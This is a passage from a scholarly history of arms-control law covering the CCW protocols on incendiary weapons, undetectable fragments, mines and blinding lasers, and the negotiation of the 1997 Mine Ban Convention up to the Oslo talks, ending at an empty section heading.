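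In a 1978 memorandum that Human Rights Watch obtained, a British official wrote that Britain had no need for napalm, but that the United States, France, Belgium, West Germany and Denmark wanted it for close air support. The official recommended rejecting both a total ban and Norway's proposal, and accepting the Dutch proposal because it matched "existing law and practice". The combat-zone exception in the 1976 Dutch text would have left close air support largely unaffected, which helps explain why Denmark could sponsor it.

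The Soviet bloc said it favored prohibition but would not accept a broad one. Human Rights Watch's *Strengthening the Humanitarian Protections of Protocol III on Incendiary Weapons* (2011) quotes a Soviet proposal from 1979 that would have protected combatants from incendiaries except within 50 to 80 kilometers of the enemy's lines, where most ground fighting takes place.

In 1979, thirteen states, including Sweden, Austria, Egypt and Mexico, proposed a ban on all use. A Mexican delegate said that most governments supported a total ban, but the American lawyer W. Hays Parks later wrote that it had little support at the preparatory conference. It is unclear from the sources who was right, but a majority would not have been enough because the conference worked by consensus.

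### What Protocol III covers

States adopted Protocol III in October 1980. It bans the use of air-dropped incendiaries within any concentration of civilians, such as a city, a village or a column of refugees. This was stricter than the Dutch proposal of 1976, which made an exception for the combat zone. The protocol is looser on other incendiaries, such as artillery shells and flamethrowers. It also forbids setting fire to forests unless the enemy is using them for cover or they are themselves a military target.

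The stricter rule for aircraft reflected the bombing of Tokyo and Vietnam. Human Rights Watch objects that incendiary weapons cause the same burns whether they are dropped from aircraft or launched from the ground, and that artillery can also scatter fire over a wide area. The objection is persuasive for rockets and shells but less so for flamethrowers, whose operators are close enough to see the target.

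Protocol III does not protect soldiers. Watts concludes that its purpose was to protect civilians, and that the omission greatly weakens any claim that incendiaries always cause unnecessary suffering. That may read too much into a text adopted by consensus, since a few states could block a rule that most wanted. Britain, which had opposed Norway's proposal, later told its forces in a military manual not to use napalm or flamethrowers directly against people.

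Protocol III applies only to weapons "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people. It excludes munitions whose incendiary effects are incidental, such as flares and smoke shells.

The protocol's definition of incendiary weapons can exclude white phosphorus. It catches fire on contact with warm air, burns at about 815°C and gives off thick smoke, which armies use to hide their movements and block the heat sensors that guide some missiles. Burning fragments can also cut through flesh to the bone, and a wound may reignite when a doctor removes the bandage. A single artillery shell can scatter 116 burning pieces up to 125 meters from where it bursts. The US Department of Defense has nonetheless said that white phosphorus is not an incendiary weapon under the protocol, because its main purposes are illumination and screening.

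The record suggests that the drafters excluded white phosphorus deliberately, although Human Rights Watch describes such loopholes as ones that the drafters either did not foresee or dismissed. Sweden's compromise proposal had expressly covered white phosphorus, but Britain refused any restriction on it in its memorandum because British forces used it for smoke and signals.

Campaigners want to define incendiary weapons by their effects, which would still permit smoke shells that cause little burning, but states have not agreed to this. The existing definition still excluded white phosphorus in October 2025, according to *Incendiary Weapons Need For Stronger Law and a New Forum* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a Harvard law clinic. Forces have used white phosphorus in several wars since 1980.

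The United States joined Protocol III only in 2009 and reserved the right to use incendiaries near civilians where it judged that they would do less harm than other weapons. American officials gave the example of a biological weapons store, where intense heat might destroy germs that an ordinary explosion would scatter. Human Rights Watch (2010) argues that the reservation undermines the protocol's rules. The example is reasonable, but the reservation covers much more than such cases and lets the attacker decide when it applies.

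### Invisible fragments and mapped minefields

The same conference adopted Protocol I, which bans weapons that injure mainly with fragments X-rays cannot detect, such as glass. Watts finds no record of serious disagreement over these weapons, which no army is known to have deployed widely. A mine with a plastic case remains lawful because plastic fragments are not its main way of injuring people.

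Natalie Nunn, in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), attributes the success of Protocol I to its early and precise wording. Precision made the rule easy to follow, but precision alone was not enough to produce a ban. Sweden's 1976 proposal defined flame munitions by how they worked, but it failed because armies wanted to keep them. Governments also rejected a Swedish proposal to ban blinding lasers.

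Landmines were harder to ban than invisible fragments because they slow attackers and steer vehicles toward waiting guns, which lets a small force hold a wide front. The conference considered banning antipersonnel mines but could not reach consensus, so it settled on Protocol II, which regulated mines and booby-traps and caused little dispute. Watts explains that its requirements came largely from military doctrine on marking and recording minefields. Armies already had good reason to map their mines, since their own soldiers might later have to cross them.

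Protocol II required forces to record the location of minefields they had planned in advance and to try to record the location of mines laid in haste. It restricted mines in populated areas where no ground fighting was under way or about to begin. Forces could scatter mines from aircraft or by artillery only if they recorded the location or used a mechanism to neutralize the mines once they had served their purpose. After the fighting, the parties had to seek agreement on clearing the mines, but the protocol did not oblige either side to clear them.

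The rules on booby-traps were stricter. Forces could not attach them to children's toys, food, medical supplies, religious objects, or wounded or dead people. This ban was absolute, although the agreement otherwise only regulated use, and it did little to constrain armies because they could still place booby-traps elsewhere.

Watts doubts that the protocol added much for an army that already took care to distinguish civilians from soldiers. Recording minefields did add something, because clearance teams can use the maps long after the troops who laid the mines have gone. But this helped only if commanders kept the maps and handed them over, and the convention gave no one the job of checking that they did. As the first review conference approached, the ICRC (1994) criticized the convention's "total lack of implementation mechanisms".

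## The ban on blinding lasers, 1986–1995

In October 1995 states added Protocol IV, the ban on blinding lasers, to the three protocols they had adopted with the CCW in 1980. The United States had opposed any such protocol as late as that January. The most detailed account of the talks is *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* by Doswald-Beck (1996), who was deputy head of the ICRC's legal division and had worked for the ban.

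### Why a rangefinder can blind

Armies have used lasers since the 1960s to measure the distance to a target by timing how long a pulse of light takes to bounce back. They later began using lasers to mark targets for guided bombs and missiles. Both uses make weapons more accurate, which can spare nearby civilians.

Lasers can also destroy a person's sight. The eye focuses a laser beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and concentrates it about 100,000 times. The beam burns the tissue or bursts blood vessels, and doctors cannot repair the damage. Peters explains in *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that the most dangerous wavelengths lie between about 400 and 1,400 nanometers, because the front of the eye lets them through. Many rangefinders operate at 1,064 nanometers. Binoculars make the injury worse by gathering more of the beam.

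This overlap made a ban hard to write. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) found no technical test to separate a laser weapon from a rangefinder. It proposed distinguishing them by function, since a rangefinder helps another weapon hit its target, while a laser weapon does the damage itself. Dazzling was also hard to separate from blinding. A laser that only dazzles at a long distance will blind at a shorter one, and a laser needs more power to dazzle in daylight than at night.

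### From science fiction to expert evidence

Sweden raised the issue of blinding lasers at the Lucerne and Lugano meetings in the 1970s, when some participants doubted that anyone would build them soon. In 1986, at an international Red Cross conference that governments also attended, Sweden and Switzerland proposed a resolution declaring the use of lasers against people illegal because it caused unnecessary suffering. A few states interested in the weapons objected. Most others thought such weapons were science fiction, so there was little debate. The conference only asked governments to take care that new weapons complied with the law.

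Sweden had no more success at the UN General Assembly in 1986 and 1987, or with two further proposals in 1988. That September, the US Army's chief lawyer issued an opinion that using lasers against people was lawful. The opinion, reproduced in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law*, treats Sweden's failure as evidence for this view, on the grounds that nobody would need a new rule if such use were already illegal. The inference is weak because states often write a treaty to settle what a general principle already forbids, as Sweden had told the General Assembly it was trying to do.

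In the opinion, the Army mainly argued that a laser was more humane than shell fragments, mines and bullets, which also blind soldiers and often kill them. It added that no rule required armies to design weapons whose wounds would heal by the end of the war.

To test such claims, the ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The first, in June 1989, brought together weapons engineers, eye specialists, psychologists and lawyers, who recommended further study. The second examined how battlefield lasers work and what they do to the eye. The third compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of regulation kept saying that it was better to be blinded than killed.

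The evidence showed that the alternative to being blinded was usually a wound the soldier would survive, not death. Rifles and similar weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, as Peters notes, and about half of all wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, while a soldier blinded by a laser never does. The experts also expected troops to find lasers unusually frightening, since the beam is silent and may be invisible. Human Rights Watch added that an army would probably shoot the soldiers it had blinded, so lasers might not save lives. The comparison undermined the Army's claim that lasers were generally more humane, although most conventional wounds are not to the eyes, and a soldier hit in the chest might well have preferred blindness.

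Thirty-seven officials from 22 countries attended the last meeting, in April 1991, in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether the law already prohibited blinding with lasers, but most still thought a specific rule was advisable and suggested adding a protocol to the CCW. The officials could therefore support a ban without first agreeing on what "unnecessary suffering" meant.

Governments were slower to respond. The ICRC drafted a resolution for the next Red Cross conference, due in late 1991, but the organizers suspended the meeting before anyone could negotiate the text. Doswald-Beck reports that many officials readily accepted limits that protected civilians but struggled with the idea of limiting injuries to soldiers in battle. Lasers were an awkward case because a soldier could aim one precisely at an enemy combatant, and the beam would not kill.

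### The draft of January 1995

The opportunity for a protocol came from the campaign against landmines. In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the CCW, and 29 parties supported the request, mainly to strengthen the rules on mines. Sweden pressed for wording that would let the preparatory meetings consider other proposals. The resulting clause did not mention lasers, and most governments were reluctant to spend time on them.

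In August 1994 Sweden and the ICRC each submitted a text. Sweden's would have banned using lasers against people "with the intention or expected result of seriously damaging the eyesight". The ICRC's began with the broader statement that "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited", which would have applied to any device. Twelve of the thirteen countries that spoke supported a ban on using lasers to blind. Many insisted that the ban must not affect rangefinders.

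The ICRC then began to campaign openly. It published an eight-page brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, sent delegates to several capitals, and asked national Red Cross societies to lobby their governments. Medical associations, veterans' groups and the World Blind Union joined the call for a ban. The ICRC's question-and-answer document *Blinding laser weapons* warns that portable lasers could, like small arms, spread widely and be used in most conflicts, and would then blind people on a large scale.

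In January 1995, at the last preparatory meeting, 25 countries spoke in favor of a protocol. The chairman produced a draft with three articles. The first banned the use of laser beams to blind people as a method of warfare, the second banned lasers "primarily designed" to blind, and the third exempted blinding that was incidental to the legitimate use of a laser. France and Britain wanted changes to the first article, and only the United States opposed any protocol.

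*Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) quotes the American delegate, Michael Matheson, as saying that the difficulties for legitimate lasers "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits". The following month, President Bill Clinton gave a different reason, writing to members of Congress that talks on lasers could distract governments from mines. Peters finds this unconvincing because the legislators Clinton wrote to were leading campaigners against mines. The consensus rule, however, allowed the United States to block the protocol without a good reason.

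### Why Washington changed its position

In the spring of 1995, the Chinese state company Norinco offered a blinding laser, the ZM-87 "Portable Laser Disturber", for sale at an arms fair in Southeast Asia. The sales leaflet said one of the weapon's main uses was "to injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. According to the company's specifications, it could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometers. It weighed about 73 pounds with its tripod and fired at two wavelengths at once, which made protective goggles less useful.

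The US Army was about to buy a laser of its own, the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which was mounted on an M16 rifle. Its official purpose was to find and disable enemy optical equipment, but the Army acknowledged that it could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. The Army planned to buy about 2,500, at $85,000 to $100,000 each.

Doswald-Beck judges that having two blinding laser weapons close to production helped the campaign for a ban, because officials in many countries could no longer dismiss such weapons as a distant prospect. McCall (1997), in *Blinded by the Light*, considers the Chinese sales effort possibly the biggest single impetus for the ban.

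In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, many of them previously unknown to the public. Doswald-Beck credits the report, the press coverage and further approaches by the ICRC with prompting a high-level review in the Pentagon. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representatives Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums had also been pressing the administration in letters since December 1994. On July 31, 1995, 51 members of Congress signed a letter urging Defense Secretary William Perry to prohibit the deliberate use of lasers to blind.

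American forces had taken experimental lasers to Somalia early that year, but their commander, Anthony Zinni, forbade troops to use them even to dazzle people. Perry consulted senior officers and found little support for blinding as a method of warfare. Jan Lodal, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that it made many people uncomfortable, "whether legal or not", and that "there were no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

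On September 1, 1995, three weeks before the review conference opened in Vienna, Perry announced that the Pentagon now prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations to ban their use. In the rest of the statement, he defended other military lasers as vital and promised to reduce accidental eye injuries through training.

The Army had signed the first production contract for the LCMS the day before, and Human Rights Watch suspected that Perry's staff had worded the policy to protect it. The phrase "unenhanced vision" left out people looking through binoculars or gunsights, the most likely targets of the LCMS. But on October 5, while delegates in Vienna were settling the protocol, the Pentagon ordered the Army to end the programme.

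Doswald-Beck's article dates the public announcement to October 12, 1996, which must be a misprint, because the article appeared in June 1996. Arkin reported the cancellation in December 1995, and Peters cites the order and the transcript of the announcement, both dated October 1995.

### Negotiating the text in Vienna

The conference assigned the laser negotiations to a committee under Wolfgang Hoffmann, a German ambassador, who wanted to finish quickly and set aside four half-days. China had not said whether it would support a protocol, but it announced at the first session that it was ready to negotiate. The delegates started from the January draft and changed it considerably.

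| Issue | Draft of January 1995 | Protocol of October 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers built to blind | No use if "primarily designed" to blind | No use if "specifically designed" to blind permanently, even as one function among several |
| Blinding people with other lasers | Forbidden as a method of warfare | States must take feasible precautions to avoid it |
| Lasers aimed at optical equipment | Not mentioned | Incidental blinding exempt |
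| Permanent blindness | Not defined | Defined by its effects and an eye-test score |
| Production | Ban proposed but not agreed | Not covered |
| Transfer | Not mentioned | Forbidden |

#### "Specifically designed"

The American delegation proposed defining the banned weapon with the key phrase of Perry's policy, and that phrase became the core of Article 1. Other delegations found "unenhanced vision" unclear, so the committee added the American explanation that the term includes vision with glasses or contact lenses.

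The word "specifically" caused more disagreement. France took it to mean "exclusively", which would have made any laser with a second purpose lawful. Britain preferred "primarily", the word in the January draft. The United States said repeatedly that the wording would cover a laser even if blinding people was only one of its functions.

The ICRC's delegate argued that a ban should not depend on an ambiguous word that would also be hard to translate, and urged the committee to write the American explanation into the text. The committee did so after the delegations most concerned had consulted their capitals.

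The American wording did not protect people using optical instruments, but it covered dual-purpose weapons that might have escaped a ban on those "primarily designed" to blind. McCall objects that a government can still avoid the ban by describing blindness as a side effect. China would have had difficulty saying that of the ZM-87, since the manufacturer had advertised it as a way to injure eyes.

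#### Banning an act or a weapon

The first article of the January draft banned blinding people with any laser. This covered the misuse of lawful devices, such as aiming a rangefinder at someone's eyes, which a ban on a weapon would not prevent. Most delegations wanted to keep the article, but it became the most contested part of the text.

Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident would face war crimes charges. Britain said that it would have to restrict its ordinary use of lasers to rule out any chance of blindness, and that this would make other weapons less accurate. Germany replied that governments should worry more about soldiers being blinded than about soldiers being prosecuted.

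Peters correctly points out that the January draft already exempted incidental blinding, and that courts often have to decide whether someone acted deliberately. But intent was harder to judge with a rangefinder than in most cases, because a gunner who aimed one at a tank might be pointing it at the commander's face. An investigator could not tell from the injury alone whether the gunner had been measuring the distance or trying to blind the commander.

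On September 29 Germany suggested a ban on ordering that people be blinded, adapted from the rule against ordering that no prisoners be taken. Some delegations said that soldiers also give orders, so individuals would still be liable. China thought the proposal too weak because it would not cover a soldier who blinded someone on his own initiative.

The United States also rejected the phrase "method of warfare" as ambiguous. Peters notes that a section of the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions has that phrase in its title. Doswald-Beck traces the objection to the country's earlier difficulties with the same words in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

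At the main session on October 3, Hoffmann offered a text that borrowed the idea of training from Perry's statement. A small group then drafted a duty to use lasers "in accordance with their normal function". Sweden found this too vague and asked a few delegations to continue informally. They produced what is now Article 2, which requires states to take "all feasible precautions", including training, to avoid permanently blinding people. The duty falls on governments, as Britain and the United States had wanted, and the text does not directly ban deliberate blinding.

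At the end of the talks, Mexico, Ecuador and Iran declared that they interpreted the protocol as prohibiting intentional blinding, and the United States objected. In November a US Army legal memorandum suggested that the parties had meant to ban only the mass blinding of soldiers, not the blinding of individuals. Leahy and Evans protested, and in May 1996 Perry rejected the memorandum's interpretation.

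#### Binoculars and gunsights

Delegates added the most disputed words in the protocol at the same evening session. Article 3 exempts blinding that is incidental to legitimate military use, "including laser systems used against optical equipment". Doswald-Beck believes that some delegations agreed to Article 2 only in return for this addition.

The exemption makes sense for a camera or an electronic night sight, because a laser can overload the sensor without reaching the eyes of the operator, who is looking at a screen. Binoculars have no sensor to disable. The laser passes through the lenses without harming them and strikes the user's eye with greater intensity than if the person had been looking without them.

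Doswald-Beck argues that Article 3 of the CCW Review Conference's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) cannot excuse blinding someone through a gunsight as incidental, because the act is deliberate and direct. Peters agrees, while Arkin concludes that the text protects only the naked eye. Arkin's reading fits the text better, because both the ban in Article 1 and the precautions in Article 2 refer only to "unenhanced vision". Doswald-Beck and Peters are persuasive about the exemption in Article 3, but it matters only where the ban applies. A laser designed solely to blind people through gunsights would seem to fall outside both the ban and the precautions. In practice it would probably blind the naked eye as well, and its owner would have to claim that this was not one of its functions.

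#### Measuring blindness

The American delegation wanted a numerical definition of blindness so that states could tell whether they were complying. It proposed a threshold of 20/400, under which fewer injuries would have counted as blindness than under Austria's proposed 20/200.

The ICRC brought John Marshall, a specialist in laser injuries to the eye, to Vienna to advise the delegates. He told them that neither figure suited the weapon. Eye-chart scores measure how blurred sight is, and the World Health Organization had developed its definitions largely for cataracts. A laser destroys part of the retina and can leave a hole in the field of vision, which these scores do not measure. Marshall recommended describing the loss as permanent, seriously disabling and irreparable.

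A few delegations insisted on a numerical threshold, and one remarked that its weapons designers needed one too. The final text has both a description and the 20/200 threshold, and leaves out temporary dazzling.

#### Sales without production

Ten states wanted to ban production and four objected. The four argued that such a ban would require verification, which the committee had no time to negotiate. Hoffmann agreed that inspectors would need intrusive access. A factory making rangefinders could look much like one making blinding lasers, so verification would have been difficult. But states could have banned production without it, as they did for biological weapons in 1972. The conference was mainly about mines, and the shortage of time may have mattered as much as the difficulty of verification.

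Austria proposed the ban on transfers, warning that a party could obey the protocol itself while supplying the weapon to a country that had not joined and would use it. Most delegations supported Austria. Several states hesitated to complicate the talks further and asked their capitals for new instructions. The ban was still uncertain on October 3 but was in the text by October 5.

A ban on transfers is hardly easier to verify than one on production, but it burdened governments less because it did not affect their own laboratories or arsenals. The ZM-87 had also just given them a reason to worry about exports. Austria also proposed a duty to consult about suspected violations, but the committee ran out of time to discuss it.

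The conference adopted the protocol by consensus on October 13, 1995. In a final declaration, the parties recognized "the need for achieving the total prohibition of blinding laser weapons", and so acknowledged that they had not yet achieved it.

### What states gave up

Before the protocol, no army had deployed blinding lasers in large numbers or come to depend on them. But Britain had fitted warships with a laser to dazzle pilots in the early 1980s, and US military intelligence thought it highly probable that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war. Doswald-Beck goes further and calls the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that no army had used in battle. This overlooks the 1899 declaration on gas shells, which also came before any large-scale use.

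There is good evidence that states gave up little by banning blinding lasers. After interviewing people who worked on the American programmes, Human Rights Watch concluded that the weapons had very limited military value. A laser needs a clear line of sight, and fog or smoke weakens the beam. Its operator cannot easily tell whether a shot has hit, so troops still have to use other means against an enemy who may or may not be blind. The new guided weapons could destroy a tank from much farther away than a laser could blind its crew. By some estimates the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons without fully fielding any system. In July 1995 the Army still had no specific tactics for using them.

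The strongest argument for the weapon was its use in small operations. In McCall's example, soldiers might dazzle and capture a sniper in a city tower instead of shelling the block. He doubts that this justified the weapon, since police and special forces already had stun grenades, and an army would probably kill a blinded sniper anyway.

The protocol also let armies keep the lasers they valued, including rangefinders, target markers and those used to disable electronic sensors. Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014) argues that many of the major powers were able to accept the ban because it was limited to weapons against people.

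Low military value does not explain the timing, though. Sweden had been making much the same proposal for two decades, and no army had found the weapon essential in that time. The Soviet threat had since gone and guided weapons had improved, but the United States still opposed the January draft, even though it already exempted the incidental effects of legitimate lasers. Some of the US armed services also wanted the weapon. The Marine Corps ranked a portable laser fourteenth among the 29 types of equipment it needed for close combat, and the Army signed its contract the day before Perry's announcement.

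The expert evidence alone did not persuade the United States either. The ICRC had published it in 1993, but American delegates in Vienna still argued that it was better to blind than to kill. The evidence mainly influenced other governments, most of which had shown no interest in the subject in 1986. By January 1995, their support for a ban had left the United States as its only opponent.

Publicity then made the programme hard to defend at home, and the Chinese laser gave the Pentagon its own reason to want a ban. American forces relied heavily on optical instruments, and the Marine Corps had warned that troops looking through binoculars at an enemy with lasers risked permanent blindness. In the Gulf War, an American soldier using a rangefinder had seen a red flash from an Iraqi bunker and immediately lost the sight in one eye. When the Pentagon announced the end of the LCMS, its spokesman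 cited a chance to stop the spread of "a new and dangerous weapon".

Doswald-Beck and Peters both represented organizations that campaigned for the protocol, so they had reason to emphasize the effect of campaigning. The order of events partly supports them: the Human Rights Watch report came in May, the congressional letter in July and the new policy in September. But the Norinco sale came in the same months, and the record does not show how much each contributed. Campaigners also faced few powerful defenders of the weapon. No government at Vienna in 1995 was counting on blinding lasers, whereas Britain's 1921 proposal to abolish submarines had failed because France and other naval powers were counting on them.

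The cancellation of the LCMS is the clearest sign that the United States gave up more than the text required. Army lawyers had argued in 1994 that even a ban on lasers designed solely to blind would not affect the LCMS, and the exemption for optical equipment gave them another argument. Perry ended the programme anyway, and later wrote that the Pentagon had no intention of paying to develop weapons it could not use.

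## The ban on antipersonnel mines, 1992–1997

When states banned blinding lasers, no army relied on them. Antipersonnel mines were harder to ban because almost every army stocked them and soldiers had laid them in dozens of wars since 1940. The 1980 protocol on mines only regulated their use, and when states revised it in May 1996, they again stopped short of a ban. But in December 1997, more than 120 states signed the Mine Ban Convention, which outlaws antipersonnel mines entirely.

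### Casualties after the fighting

A typical antipersonnel mine holds between 10 and 250 grams of explosive and goes off under the pressure of a foot. It can stay live for decades, and mines from the Second World War were still injuring people in Libya fifty years later. Most victims are civilians who step on a mine after a war has ended, according to the ICRC's *Basic Facts*.

The ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996) reported about 2,000 mine casualties a month, including about 900 deaths. In Cambodia one person in 236 was an amputee, compared with one in 22,000 in the United States, which has no minefields. A mine cost about $3 to buy and between $200 and $1,000 to clear. In 1994 UN teams removed about 85,000 mines, while armed forces laid an estimated two to five million new ones.

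Some of these figures were rough. The US State Department estimated that 84 million mines lay uncleared around the world, but Finland later questioned such estimates, and local searches sometimes found very few mines. Contractors who cleared 2,010 kilometers of road in Mozambique, much of it closed for years, found only 28. But even a few mines could do great harm. In three months of work, a clearance team found four mines in Mapulenge, a Mozambican village at the center of a community of about 10,000 people. The village had stood empty for four years because of its reputation for mines.

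### The campaign and the chemical weapons analogy

Surgeons and aid workers saw mine injuries long before diplomats took an interest. In October 1992 six nongovernmental organizations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). They included Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, which fitted amputees with artificial limbs. Senator Leahy sponsored legislation that stopped US exports of antipersonnel mines starting in 1992. The ICRC endorsed a total ban in February 1994. By mid-1997 the ICBL had more than 1,000 member groups in 54 countries, according to Wurst's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*.

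The political scientist Richard Price argues in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) that campaigners succeeded by tying the case against mines to moral rules that governments already accepted, such as the principle of distinction and the stigma on chemical weapons. A stigma here is a shared judgement that a weapon is unacceptable, and it can restrain even states outside a treaty.

The comparison with gas helped campaigners answer the objection that armies needed mines, because states had outlawed gas even though it was useful. Campaigners called mines a weapon of mass destruction in slow motion, and the ICRC wrote that over fifty years mines had probably killed and injured more people than nuclear and chemical weapons combined.

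Price also describes how campaigners shifted the burden of proof to defense ministries, which had treated mines as ordinary equipment and had never had to justify them. Officials now had to explain in public why they needed the weapon, and few had any research to cite.

The treaty itself shows some trace of the chemical weapons analogy. Its first draft drew on the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention and, like that convention, barred states from exempting themselves from particular articles. This is weak evidence for Price's argument, because drafters would probably have borrowed from the newest disarmament treaty anyway. The analogy was also loose, because armies in the Second World War had laid mines by the million but mostly kept their gas in storage. The shift in the burden of proof is easier to document, because it led the ICRC to commission a study of what mines had achieved in war.

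### The Red Cross study of military value

Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had advised the UN on demining, wrote most of the study. A historian searched military libraries for published records, and the survey covered 26 conflicts since 1940. It examined whether forces had laid mines as law and military doctrine required, and whether the mines had served their purpose. In February 1996, eight military experts from eight countries, including Blagden, met in Geneva and agreed on the conclusions. By August 1997, 55 serving and retired officers from 19 countries had endorsed them.

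The study found no conflict in which antipersonnel mines had played a major role in the outcome. Rhodesia, for example, mined its border in the 1970s to keep out guerrillas. The first belt was 25 meters wide, and men with shovels crossed it in about two hours. The army widened it to 300 meters and then to two kilometers, but guerrillas still got through. Iraq laid an estimated nine million mines to defend Kuwait in 1990 and 1991, but an American division broke through in two hours instead of the 18 it had expected. In Korea, Chinese infantry accepted the losses and walked across minefields. In Vietnam, the Viet Cong stole American mines and used them against American troops.

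The record on rules of use was just as poor. Armies had mapped minefields carefully and cleared them promptly in a few cases, chiefly the wars between India and Pakistan. Those were short, fairly static wars between disciplined armies, and much of the mined land was farmland that both countries valued. Elsewhere, soldiers under fire rarely mapped the mines they laid. Where armies fenced minefields, villagers often took the posts and wire to use in houses and livestock pens.

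Many serving officers disagreed. The US Army called mines a "force multiplier" that let a smaller force do the work of a larger one, and said they saved American soldiers' lives. Finland's defense ministry considered them essential against invasion. Australia's defense minister, Ian McLachlan, disputed the study's statement that Australian forces had not kept full records of their minefields in Vietnam. He wrote that they had fenced and recorded the minefields and cleared them before leaving, and the ICRC printed his correction.

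The study has other weaknesses. It used only public sources, and the ICRC had already called for a ban. In January 1994 the ICRC had put similar questions to a group of national military experts, who unanimously called the mine a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative. The 1996 group, whose members attended in a personal capacity, unanimously reached the opposite conclusion, so the choice of experts evidently mattered.

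Judging mines by whether they decided wars also set a high standard, since few weapons decide a war alone. A minefield that delays an attack by an hour may be well worth laying. Hugh Beach, a British general who endorsed the study, accepted that antipersonnel mines made anti-tank minefields slightly more effective, but he thought the gain "simply not worth the candle" compared with the suffering they caused.

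An earlier report is harder to dismiss because the Pentagon had commissioned it. In 1994 the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research center, concluded that antipersonnel mines were much less useful than anti-tank mines and would have high value only if enemy infantry reached close range, left their vehicles and attacked separately from their armor. In April 1996 fifteen retired American officers wrote that a ban would not endanger US forces. They included Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander in the Gulf War, and former commanders of US forces in Korea.

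Overall, the evidence suggests that most armies could manage without the weapon, though at some disadvantage. Governments acted before measuring that disadvantage. Friesen's *Historical Uses Study* (1999) shows that in October 1999, nearly two years after Canada had signed the ban, its defense department was still studying how the loss of the mines would affect land operations. In 2004, ten officers from eight countries reviewed the ICRC study and reaffirmed it.

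### The protocol of May 1996

During this argument, the CCW's members were revising their rules on mines. On May 3, 1996, they adopted Amended Protocol II by consensus, in an attempt to make mines less dangerous to civilians without giving them up.

The protocol requires every antipersonnel mine to produce a metal-detector signal at least as strong as that from eight grams of iron. Plastic mines with almost no metal had made clearance especially slow. Antipersonnel mines outside fenced, marked and guarded areas, and all those scattered from aircraft or by artillery, must self-destruct and have a backup mechanism that deactivates them. No more than one in ten may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days.

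These rules improved on the 1980 protocol, and the new text also covered civil wars, where forces used most mines. Inside marked areas, the text still allows mines that do not self-destruct, so Wurst goes too far in describing it as an eventual ban on such mines.

Supporters of a ban were dismayed. States could delay complying with the rules on detectability and self-destruction for up to nine years after the protocol took effect. Goldblat, in *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons*, expected the technical changes to do little to reduce casualties. The rules on marking also relied on discipline that the ICRC study had rarely found in practice.

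Self-destructing mines caused the deepest disagreement. American officials said that their "smart" mines were not the ones maiming civilians, and they were largely right, since most casualties came from cheap mines that stayed live for years. But the ICRC predicted in its study that armies would scatter the new mines in far greater numbers, in places nobody could map, and that civilian casualties would rise steeply. That forecast was uncertain, but exempting smart mines also had a political drawback, because it would have let rich countries keep their mines while poorer ones were asked to give up theirs.

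By the end of the review conference, more than 40 states had declared support for a total ban, but Wurst reports that only four had backed wording for one during the talks. The conference worked by consensus, so there was little point in proposing a ban that Russia, China or the United States would block.

### A deadline and a new forum

Eight states, including Canada, Austria, Norway and Mexico, had been discussing another route with the ICRC and the ICBL since January 1996, according to Kirkey's *Washington's response to the Ottawa Land Mines Process*. When the review ended, Canada invited governments that favored a ban to Ottawa that October. Each government decided for itself whether it was committed enough to take part fully. Fifty took part fully, and 24 others came as observers.

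At the closing session the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by asking all governments to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) reports that success was far from certain and that only about 50 governments then publicly supported a comprehensive ban. Maslen and Herby later belonged to the ICRC's delegation at the final negotiations.

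In December 1996 the UN General Assembly urged states to negotiate a treaty banning antipersonnel mines "as soon as possible", but did not specify where they should negotiate it. Ten states abstained and none voted against. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *International Strategy Conference* gives 155 votes in favor, while Maslen and Herby give 157.

The United States wanted to negotiate a ban in the Conference on Disarmament, a 61-member body in Geneva that also works by consensus. Its members included the major mine producers, and the American official Ralph Earle argued that no ban could stop irresponsible use unless the exporters joined it. The Russian ambassador Sergey Lavrov likewise said an agreement would be senseless without them. This was a reasonable concern, but by mid-1997 the conference had still not agreed on an agenda. In June it appointed a coordinator to consult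 on whether to hold talks about mines, but Syria's delegate had to leave the room so that the others could reach consensus on even this step.

The stand-alone process moved much faster. Austria circulated a draft within weeks of Axworthy's speech, and 111 governments discussed it in Vienna in February 1997. In Brussels in June, 97 states signed a declaration calling for a comprehensive ban and agreed to finish the text in Oslo in September. Only states that supported the declaration could vote at Oslo. Others, including opponents of a ban, could attend only as observers.

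By mid-1997 the ICBL counted 30 countries that had banned or suspended use of the mines. Britain's new Labour government stopped using them in May. The policy it inherited had allowed Britain to keep some stocks and import smart mines. Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against mines, died the day before the Oslo conference opened, and her death brought heavy press coverage.

### The American demands at Oslo

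The United States had called for the eventual elimination of antipersonnel mines in 1994, but it only observed the Ottawa process until August 1997, when it announced that it would join the negotiations in full. Velin's *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (1997) reports that 90 states took part at Oslo and 32 observed. The American delegation wanted four main changes to the draft treaty.

#### An exception for Korea

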